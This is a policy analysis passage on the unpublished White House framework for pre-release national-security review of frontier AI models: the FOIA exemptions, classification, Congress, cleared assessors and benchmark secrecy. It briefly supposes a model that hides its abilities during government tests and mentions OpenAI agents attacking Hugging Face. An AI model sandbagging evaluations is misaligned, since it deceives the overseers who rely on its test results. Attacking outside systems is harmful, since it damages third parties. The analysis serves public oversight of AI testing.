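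On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Both accounts could be right, since *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) refers to more than one meeting that day. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the framework.

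The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked, among other things, whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer presumably matters to UK AISI, which tests some of the same companies' models. No text seems to have been published by early December.

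### What people briefed on it have described

The public knows the contents only from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer does not let others download them), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It reportedly excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

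The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". In the invented hacking test with 200 tasks and a threshold of 120, suppose the best model in June solves 125 tasks. By December the best model solves 180, and a smaller company's new model solves 130. The smaller company's model is over the threshold and better at hacking than anything available in June, but it is 50 tasks behind the leader, so its developer could reasonably say it is not state-of-the-art. If a model must meet all three reported conditions to be reviewed, the government might never review this one.

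The report about access is ambiguous too. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to suggest that companies would have to restrict their own staff. If she is right, a company that uses its newest model to write software could lose much of that help for a month by volunteering. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, since the order directs officials to set insider-risk rules for the government's access.

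Asking for nearly finished models means reviewers test something close to what customers will get, but have little time to get a problem fixed. They also learn nothing about how the company used earlier versions internally. This is a serious gap because, as Nolan pointed out, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on an unreleased model.

Excluding open models might give a developer an incentive to release a dangerous model openly to avoid the review. It also leaves out Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although CAISI can test those once anyone can download them.

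Outsiders can discuss these possible faults only because somebody talked to reporters. The leak also shows how little the secrecy protects the framework from a foreign state. Officials briefed employees of several large companies, and Axios had an outline within about two days. A foreign intelligence service seeking the text would have more time, more money and fewer scruples than a reporter. Smaller developers, researchers, customers and allied governments are the most likely to remain uninformed.

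### Four reasons for secrecy, applied to the rules

An invented framework helps show which reasons for keeping the test secret also apply to the rules. In it, the developer of a closed model submits the model to CAISI 30 days before trusted partners get it. The NSA tests the model, and the NSA director decides by day 20 whether it meets the threshold. To become a partner, an organisation must run critical infrastructure and have a security team on duty at all hours. A developer can appeal a decision to the National Cyber Director within five days. An annex lists the threshold score, the partners' names, the address of the storage site and the names of the people with keys.

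A hostile state could train its model on stolen hacking tasks because each attempt produces a score. The framework's submission deadline, partner criteria and appeals route contain no tasks to attempt. The state's engineers could read the whole framework except the annex without making their model any better at hacking.

The main text contains no dangerous content such as facts about viruses, bombs or unpatched software. Someone drafting a real framework might include such content when illustrating the threshold with an example, such as a particular way of shutting down a power station. They could remove the example or put it in the annex.

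**Contamination.** Publishing the framework would not expose test answers, because it would give models only the rules. A model that hides its abilities during tests might recognise one if its training data described how the government tests new models on isolated machines with detailed logs. But the order and news reports already online describe much of this, so publishing the framework would add little.

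**Revealed weaknesses.** This reason has more force. The Next Web considers the administration's strongest available argument to be that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what reviewers check and what they leave out. If it revealed that reviewers never test attacks on the control systems of power stations, a criminal might guess that developers had paid less attention to blocking them. But the framework could state who tests a model, and by what date, without listing the attacks they try. The Next Web also points out that an attacker learns little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes.

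If developers can avoid the review by releasing a model openly, officials might also want to keep that weakness in the rules quiet until they have fixed it. But they had already told the companies best placed to use the loophole. Meta and Nvidia, which both release open models, were at the meeting. Keeping the guidance unpublished therefore mostly hides the loophole from people who might complain about it.

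### The parts that might need protection

The location of the storage site and the names of the people with keys should clearly stay secret, since nobody outside the review needs them. Some of the cybersecurity requirements may also be sensitive. The rule that officials must log every use of the model is safe to publish, but a description of the logging software might help a thief avoid being logged.

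Whether to publish partners' names is a harder question. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 and noted that the criteria for choosing them were unpublished. If a thief had a 1 per cent chance of getting into each one in a given month, the chance of getting into at least one would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The actual risk depends on the partners' security and on whether they hold a copy of the model or only use it over the internet. But if the list were published, a thief would not have to find out who the partners are. The list would also show which banks and hospitals had not had early help with their defences.

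The names also matter for fairness. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Published criteria would make such a choice harder to defend, but nobody could notice it without seeing the list. One solution is to publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry immediately, and the names after the model's general release, when early access no longer matters. Partners that still hold something worth stealing could stay off the list for longer.

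De Mooy suggests modeling the threshold on American export controls, which for decades set public limits on things like encryption key length and computer hardware performance, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Exporters could look up whether the rules applied to their products.

The comparison is imperfect because a company chooses the length of an encryption key but discovers how good its model is at hacking only by testing it. De Mooy therefore proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by secret tests. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ calculations during training, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A developer planning to train a 500-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion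 tokens could therefore work out beforehand that training would take about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, just below the American threshold and well above the European one.

As De Mooy acknowledges, developers can keep their training just under such a limit, and more efficient methods make the limit less meaningful. Further training can also give a model new abilities with very little computing power. A public screen would therefore miss some dangerous models unless officials could also call in models below the limit for review. But it would let most companies know early whether to expect a review, without disclosing any hacking tasks.

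The evidence against a model in an appeal might include the steps it took to break into a copy of a real network, which officials would have good reason to classify. They could still publish who hears an appeal, how long the developer has to file it and which decisions are possible. De Mooy wants a written explanation for every decision, with narrow redactions, and suggests a fixed list of outcomes running from "proceed" to a restriction under a named law. She would also let the model go ahead by default if the deadline passes without a decision. That could be a bad rule if reviewers had found something alarming just before the deadline, but publishing the framework would at least show whether it has any rule for that situation.

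### The case for waiting

The best argument for withholding the framework is probably that it may soon need to change. Evaluators are still learning how to test these models, as OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Pro showed. If officials publish a rule and then change it twice in a year, they will annoy companies that planned around the first version, and critics will call the government incompetent. Officials might keep a bad rule to avoid this.

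The argument supports keeping a draft private for a few weeks, or publishing it with a version number and a warning that it will change. It is a weaker reason to withhold a text that officials call complete and that companies have agreed to use. Private rules can also change without outsiders noticing. A developer briefed in August might find in November that the government had moved the deadline, and have no public text to cite.

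Secrecy might also encourage companies to be frank. A developer is more likely to admit that its model did something frightening if the admission will not appear in the news, and the three companies that commented on the draft may have been blunter in private. This is a good reason to protect the companies' models, test results and comments, but not to hide the final rules. Those rules include the promises of confidentiality that make frankness possible, and companies that officials have not briefed cannot rely on promises they have never seen.

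Defenders can also argue that a voluntary scheme binds nobody, so the public has no more right to read it than to read the minutes of a meeting. The law supports them on the scheme being non-binding. Just Security explained that the president could not lawfully have used this order to create a mandatory licence unless an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, authorised it.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI surely knew of the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic when, two weeks later, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration had reportedly approved it.

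Those events show how much pressure the government can apply, but they happened before the framework was finished. The framework might limit that pressure, perhaps by setting a firm deadline, or it might make the pressure routine. Neither the think tank nor the framework's defenders, who call it harmless because it is voluntary, can know which.

Even a voluntary review scheme affects people outside it. If companies can advertise that a model has completed the review, a hospital may choose that model over a rival's. The hospital would want to know whether completing the review means that officials found nothing dangerous or only that 30 days had passed. Anyone who defends secrecy because the scheme is voluntary would have to explain why the hospital has no stake in knowing this.

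Semafor's columnist was more relaxed, arguing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which people flew long before anyone knew how to make flying reasonably safe. Nobody can yet certify a model as safe, he argued, so critics should not assume that officials are hiding a finished method for doing so. He may well be right, but if the framework is thin, publishing it would do no harm and would help the public decide how much to trust the review. Embarrassment is a plausible motive for the secrecy, although there is no direct evidence of it.

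### What the critics want published

Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the White House's decision "baffling". He wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology, as Forlini reported. Publishing the framework would address his objection to secrecy, but companies could still ignore it because it is voluntary.

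Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected from nearly the opposite direction. He told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The framework as reported does not sound very burdensome, since it is a voluntary review of a few closed models and leaves out many developers. But its undefined terms support his claim that it would be arbitrary, because an official can read "national-security risk" broadly for one company and narrowly for another.

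Smaller and open-source developers have a more practical complaint. A large company that knows the rules can set aside a month for the review and prepare its model for a secured environment, while a smaller one may learn only two weeks before a launch that it should have done the same. According to Nolan, companies that release open models are unsure whether they could volunteer. Some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others may benefit from the exclusion because they avoid a delay that their larger rivals face.

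It is unclear how many of them know the rules. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, but Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. The Next Web suggested that briefing the open-source developers would resolve most of the competition complaint. It probably would for those companies, but it would not help hospitals or voters.

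Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, and included the Center for American Progress and R Street. Gold also reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the framework under FOIA earlier that month.

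The signatories accept that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security, but they want the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" made public. They argue that a text known only to the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules for frontier models. The argument about Congress is strong, though officials could meet that need by sending members a copy in confidence.

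The Next Web's complaint that the coalition did not engage with the security argument is mostly fair. The signatories concede that some secrecy may be necessary, but they never identify which parts need it, and "operational details" could include things that should stay secret, such as how guards protect the storage site. They also wrote that the framework lets the government deny the public access to a model. That may be how it works in practice, but the order gives the government no such power, and the signatories had not seen the framework. A narrower request for the definitions, deadlines, agency roles, partner criteria and appeal rules would have been harder to refuse.

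The critics have the better argument about those parts. None of the four reasons for keeping a test secret does much to justify hiding a deadline or the name of the agency that receives a model. The administration could address the security concern by withholding only an annex, and it has not publicly explained why the rest must also stay private.

### The Accord, the task force and the December meeting

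On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a different voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This time the text, which fits on one page, appeared on Truth Social, Trump's social network, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, with attention to hacking, biological and chemical threats, and stop the models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will make sure this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor will assess it, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any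 problems.

The public can now compare a company's behaviour with a written promise. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* noted that this might let the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, punish a company that broke its promise. But the Accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and gives no standards for the auditors, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds.

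There is some confusion even about this short public text. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, wrote that the companies had agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, which would go beyond the promises President Biden obtained in 2023. The four commitments mention an external auditor or evaluator, but not embedding or whistle-blowing. Readers can check this in the text, but they cannot check competing accounts of the August framework in the same way because it is unpublished.

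The Accord covers how companies monitor their own models, while the framework covers how the government examines them. The Cato Institute, which generally liked the Accord, criticised it for leaving unclear when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with what tools. The unpublished framework may specify some of this.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and three other senior officials. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which puts the deadline at 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its members are supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, a much wider group than the one that saw the framework. They are also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies,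 according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Neither law firm mentions a plan to review or release the framework.

Task force members met the six companies on 3 December and then announced deadlines for carrying out the Accord (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and its independent board committee should aim to have met to review compliance. In January, a journalist can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but perhaps not whether the auditor is competent.

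The White House also disclosed one security finding, which officials and companies repeated. The government assessed that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's report gives no evidence for that conclusion and does not mention the review framework.

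## Courts, Congress and cleared assessors as checks on secret testing

On 7 August 2026, a few days after the White House declined to publish the framework, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it from four government bodies under FOIA. Two were White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The others were the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the June order against Anthropic. Protect Democracy also asked who takes part, who the trusted partners are and what legal authority the government claims, and it requested similar records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July.

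ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued all four bodies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the information could be out of date within weeks, because developers keep releasing models and each release may go through a review whose rules outsiders can't read. It asks the court to order the records released by 30 September.

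The complaint seeks only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" and expressly excludes the classified tests and thresholds. Protect Democracy could therefore win without exposing any hacking tasks, and the case will not settle whether officials were right to classify the benchmark.

The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages showed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

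In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. On 30 October, however, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four defendants that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government was refusing to produce key documents despite the agreement. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list named after a 1973 case, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its reasons. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) set out the contents:

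| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

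The index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. ONCD also wrote that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to it. A hospital that buys nothing from a leading AI company may therefore have had no way to get early access.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these exemptions. They are still only the government's claims.

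### Is the framework classified after all?

Exemption 1 is the most surprising claim. Twelve weeks after the request, ONCD claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had defended the decision not to publish by saying that unclassified things need not be broadcast. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) used that remark and the wording of Executive Order 14409 to argue that only the benchmarking was meant to be secret.

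The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely. Or the framework may contain one classified paragraph, perhaps the threshold, which would make the whole document classified. Somebody may also have classified it after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, allows this, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency head, the deputy head or a designated senior official.

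Exemption 1 applies only if an official has properly classified the record, which includes being able to describe the expected damage. The order tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. None of the order's three classification levels is defined by "grave damage." The nearest is Top Secret, which is defined by "exceptionally grave damage." It would be remarkable to apply that label to a text that officials had discussed with several companies in August. The government will probably have to be more precise in a sworn statement to the court.

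The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The ban applies to the purpose of secrecy, so smaller AI companies that complain about their rivals' private briefings would need to show more than an unfair effect on competition. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of a history of pitting companies against one another. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of why an official classified this particular document.

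Judges decide FOIA cases for themselves, and the agency has the burden of proof. But in national-security cases they give a lot of weight to an official's sworn account of the danger, partly because they doubt their own ability to predict what a foreign spy could do with a document. Judges can also read the record in private. A judge could read seven pages in less than an hour and see whether they describe the defences of a storage site or only a submission deadline.

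The judge must also consider whether the agency can release part of a record. Protect Democracy asked for this in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), but ONCD maintains that it cannot reasonably separate any part. That claim is hard to believe for the whole framework. If officials followed the classification order, they marked which portions are secret, so separating the rest should be easy.

The government could much more easily resist a request for the benchmark itself. Tasks built on real systems easily meet the test for classification. Generic tasks are more debatable, but a judge would probably accept an official's statement that releasing them would save an adversary time. The government would have more trouble withholding the number of tasks or the number found to be faulty. An official could still argue that such facts reveal something in combination, and a judge might defer to that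 too.

### The statute and the customer lists

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold, and it can overlap with Exemption 1. The Justice Department's case summary *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) describes a case about intelligence records. The court's central question under both exemptions was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The statute in that case protects intelligence sources and methods in general.

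ONCD relies on a narrower law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed so that companies could report attacks without fear of lawsuits or publicity. It protects "cyber threat indicators", such as the details of a software flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a technique for blocking an attack, that someone shares with the government or receives from it under the Act. A report that hackers are exploiting a mail server easily fits these categories, but a rule about when a developer must submit its model doesn't fit them unless a court reads "defensive measure" very broadly. The framework's instructions for protecting a borrowed model might fit that term better.

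The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. Its expiry would probably make no difference here, because the Act continues to protect information obtained before it expires, and the newest record on the index dates from 17 September.

For the partner messages, the government has a better argument under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information supplied by someone outside the government. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It is generally enough that the company keeps the information private, as most companies do with their customer lists, and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

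But the decision to make a customer a trusted partner is the government's own information, even if a company supplied the name. Officials could perhaps release the number of partners in each industry without identifying anyone's customers. The exemption doesn't protect the framework itself, and the government hasn't claimed it for the framework.

### Secret law and a voluntary scheme

If Exemptions 1 and 3 fail, the framework's secrecy depends on Exemption 5, which covers internal government documents that an agency could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It is best known for protecting deliberation. An official should be able to suggest a bad rule in a draft without the suggestion becoming public, or colleagues will stop making suggestions.

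The protection generally ends when the agency adopts a rule. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1975 in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* Sears, the department-store company, wanted memos in which the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board had explained whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Court ordered the agency to release the memos explaining decisions not to bring a case, because those decisions were final and the memos amounted to the agency's "working law". Memos explaining a decision to go ahead could stay private, because the Board itself had yet to decide those cases.

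The May draft of the executive order is on the protected side of this line. It predates the order Trump signed, and the government says it contains a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It is also the only record the government has offered when asked what legal authority the framework rests on. Protect Democracy may therefore lose its claim to the draft and still not know what that authority is.

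The July framework seems to be a settled position rather than a protected draft. An official called it complete, and staff took companies through it four days after its date. The government could reply that it was still changing. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported on 5 August that officials were considering extending it, and that defenders of the secrecy had argued that the document was still evolving. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* that even the last version of a draft can be protected if the agency never treated it as its settled position. But the possibility of amendment cannot be enough on its own to protect a document, since an agency may amend any rule. If officials were already using the framework to decide which models to review, they were treating it as settled.

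It is less clear whether a scheme that companies may refuse to join can be law. The government can argue that the labour lawyer's decisions determined whether people could pursue a legal claim, whereas a company that ignores the framework loses no legal right, so the text is more like an offer. The practical reply, which the legal publisher Mondaq also gives, is that companies may feel almost compelled to join.

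The better reply is that the framework directs the government even if it doesn't bind the companies. Once a developer volunteers, officials use the text to decide who tests the model and which customers get it first. In *Tax Analysts v. IRS* (1997), a federal appeals court ordered the tax agency to disclose the legal analysis in advice to its field offices, even though those offices were not formally bound to follow it. That precedent helps Protect Democracy, but a judge could distinguish it because the advice was about taxes that people have to pay.

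Exemption 5 also covers the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own FOIA request for the framework and told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege". That is slightly overstated, because the privilege can cover advice prepared for the president wherever a copy is held. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely as policy to follow. Officials went further with the framework and took it outside the government.

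Protect Democracy could win all these arguments and still not get the text, because the rule against secret working law overrides the protection for deliberation but not a proper classification. The case probably depends on whether a judge believes that releasing seven pages of procedure could gravely damage national security.

### Why "people could cheat" is no longer enough

For thirty years the government could have made a simpler argument, that releasing the framework might help people avoid the review. In *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, let the bureau withhold parts of a manual that taught new agents how to watch suspects. The court relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". It read this to include any mainly internal document whose release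 would significantly risk helping people get around the law.

The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington state, had asked for maps and data showing how far an explosion at the base's weapons store might reach. The Navy refused on safety grounds. The Court held, eight to one, that "personnel rules" means rules about employees, such as hiring, pay and discipline, and does not cover blast maps. If the Navy thought the maps dangerous, it could classify them, find another exemption or ask Congress for a new one.

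ONCD has not claimed Exemption 2 for the framework, and could hardly do so after *Milner*. A different exemption still protects guidelines that would help people break the law, but only in records compiled for law enforcement. The administration would find it awkward to claim that exemption for a scheme it calls voluntary, since a company that declines the review breaks no law.

*Milner* does not affect properly classified benchmarks, but it matters for unclassified tests such as PortBench, CAISI's private coding test. If someone requested the tasks under FOIA, CAISI could not legally refuse solely because of the risk of contamination. Marking the tasks as controlled unclassified information would not exempt them either. CAISI could use Exemption 4 for tasks that a company supplied in confidence, but it might have to rely on a broad reading of Exemption 5 for its own.

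An agency in this position would be tempted to classify a harmless test just to keep it out of training data. Congress could remove that temptation with a short statute that exempts test items from disclosure while evaluators are using them.

### What Congress can do without publishing anything

FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. Members can read classified material without a security clearance, although their staff need one and the executive branch can still resist a request. A committee could question NSA officials in a closed hearing about how they chose the threshold, whether they have changed it and how many tasks they have found faulty.

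So far, members of Congress have mostly asked for the framework in public. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told The Daily Signal that the decision to block its release was disappointing. An individual member cannot force the White House to hand it over, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

Congress also has leverage through the 2015 Act, because GOLD EAGLE depends on the Act's legal protections for companies that share information. A senior official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to Protect Democracy's court filings. In August the Senate voted to extend the protections to 11 December, while the House passed a spending bill that left the extension out. Members could have made their votes conditional on seeing GOLD EAGLE's terms and the framework, in confidence if necessary.

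Closed oversight works only if someone present can judge the answers, and few members of Congress or their staff have ever built a hacking test. Members also struggle to tell the public what they learn. Outsiders could not check either Senator Warner's account of the Mythos exercise or the unnamed official's milder one.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would have civilians lead the testing instead of the NSA. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. A civilian evaluator would have a clear advantage because it does not hack foreign networks. The NSA does, and a month with an unreleased model could be useful to its hackers as well as its testers. A civilian body such as CAISI also has more experience of publishing results.

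Civilian leadership does not guarantee independence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politicians alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. Both may be right, but neither outcome would make the centre freer to criticise the White House. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to write tasks about real networks, and cleared staff to run them.

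### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists wants to keep the test classified but let someone outside the deciding agencies check it. It argues that because the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the problem, because other officials help develop the benchmark and advise on the threshold, though none has a veto.

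In the invented test of 200 tasks, suppose the threshold is 120 and a new model solves 117. The director looks at the result and lowers the threshold to 115. There may be a good reason, such as the discovery that several tasks reject correct answers. Or the NSA may want 30 days with this particular model. From outside, and perhaps even from the developer's side, the two look the same. (There is no public evidence that the NSA has done anything like this.)

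Under the Federation's proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government under long contracts. The proposal suggests four of them, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff with experience of AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

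The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess, which is an advantage over a commercial auditor. But they are not independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The department would choose the assessors and already pays for most of them, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. Even honest researchers there may hesitate to tell their main customer that its benchmark is bad. It would help if another agency commissioned the work and the assessors sent their full report to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to the NSA.

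The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which outside assessors test cloud services before federal agencies use them. Cloud companies normally pay their own assessors, and the Federation's version improves on that arrangement. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so anyone can judge whether the assessors are applying a sensible standard. With a classified benchmark, the public would have to trust the assessors about the standard too.

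The Federation accepts that an extra assessor takes time. The delay depends on what the assessor checks. If it audits the benchmark once, before officials use a new version, no developer has to wait. If it repeats the test on every model, the work has to fit into the 30 days. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would take 80 hours, or a little over three days, if each attempt takes two hours and 50 can run at once. Arguing about the result could take longer, and a developer might reasonably worry that two sets of officials and researchers would use up all 30 days.

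A sample would be quicker. Earlier audits of public coding tests found serious faults in a large share of their tasks. If 60 of the 200 tasks were faulty, an assessor who drew 20 at random would almost certainly pick at least one of them. If only 10 were faulty, the chance would be about 66 per cent. A sample is therefore good for catching a badly broken test but not for certifying a sound one. (Both figures assume that the assessor recognises a faulty task when looking at it.)

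The proposal describes the cost as manageable without giving a figure, and a rough estimate supports this. If five experts each spent three hours reviewing each of the 200 tasks, the work would take 3,000 hours, or about 1.7 staff-years. At an assumed $400,000 per staff-year, including overheads, that is less than $700,000. Recruiting people with both the clearance and the skill may be harder than funding the work.

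Cleared assessors could also challenge the classification of test material, a right that outsiders lack. Executive Order 13526 gives this right to authorised holders of classified information who believe in good faith that it shouldn't be classified, and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. An assessor who found that 50 of the tasks copied public exercises could ask the NSA to declassify them. Cleared engineers at AI companies would have the same right if officials let them see the test.

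Even without an assessor present, the NSA could make it easier to detect a secretly changed threshold. Before testing a model, it could put the threshold and a long random number in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The code would not reveal the threshold. A judge or a committee could later recompute the code from the file and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the threshold had not changed since the code was published, but not that it was sensible.

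The Federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualifies. Publishing the criteria needs no classified information, and it fits the view of Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

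Published criteria would fix less than the Federation hopes if officials choose partners only from customer lists that companies submit. The power company might meet every criterion and never be considered because it buys its software from a different supplier. NIST would also have to set out how an organisation can apply on its own and who is accountable if it is turned down.

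## Public rules with secret details: AI developers, nuclear plants and bank stress tests

Several organisations already publish the rules of a test but hide some details. AI developers publish the thresholds they apply to their own models but keep many test items private. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description of the attackers a nuclear plant must withstand, and gives the specifics only to the plants and others who need them. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, long withheld parts of its annual stress test from the large banks it tested.

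### Thresholds that AI companies publish

The safety policies of OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy) describe in words which model capabilities require the company to take special precautions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model at the level below, High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

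In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking. A hospital's head of security could look up the definition of that level and learn roughly what the company thought Astra could do, without seeing the tasks behind the decision. The government has published no comparable definition of a covered frontier model, so she could not do the same if the NSA designated Astra as one.

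Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and reported findings on both for Claude Opus 5.5. CB-1 covers giving people with basic scientific training help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping more expert groups make new weapons that could do far more damage. Many of the questions behind such findings are private, partly because they could teach readers something dangerous. Outsiders know which dangers Anthropic is worried about, but they have to trust that its questions measure them well.

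That trust is easier to give when a finding goes against the company's interests. The Critical designation made extra work for OpenAI, although it may also have made the model more appealing to some customers. A finding that a model falls below a threshold saves the company work, so outsiders have more reason to want someone else to check it.

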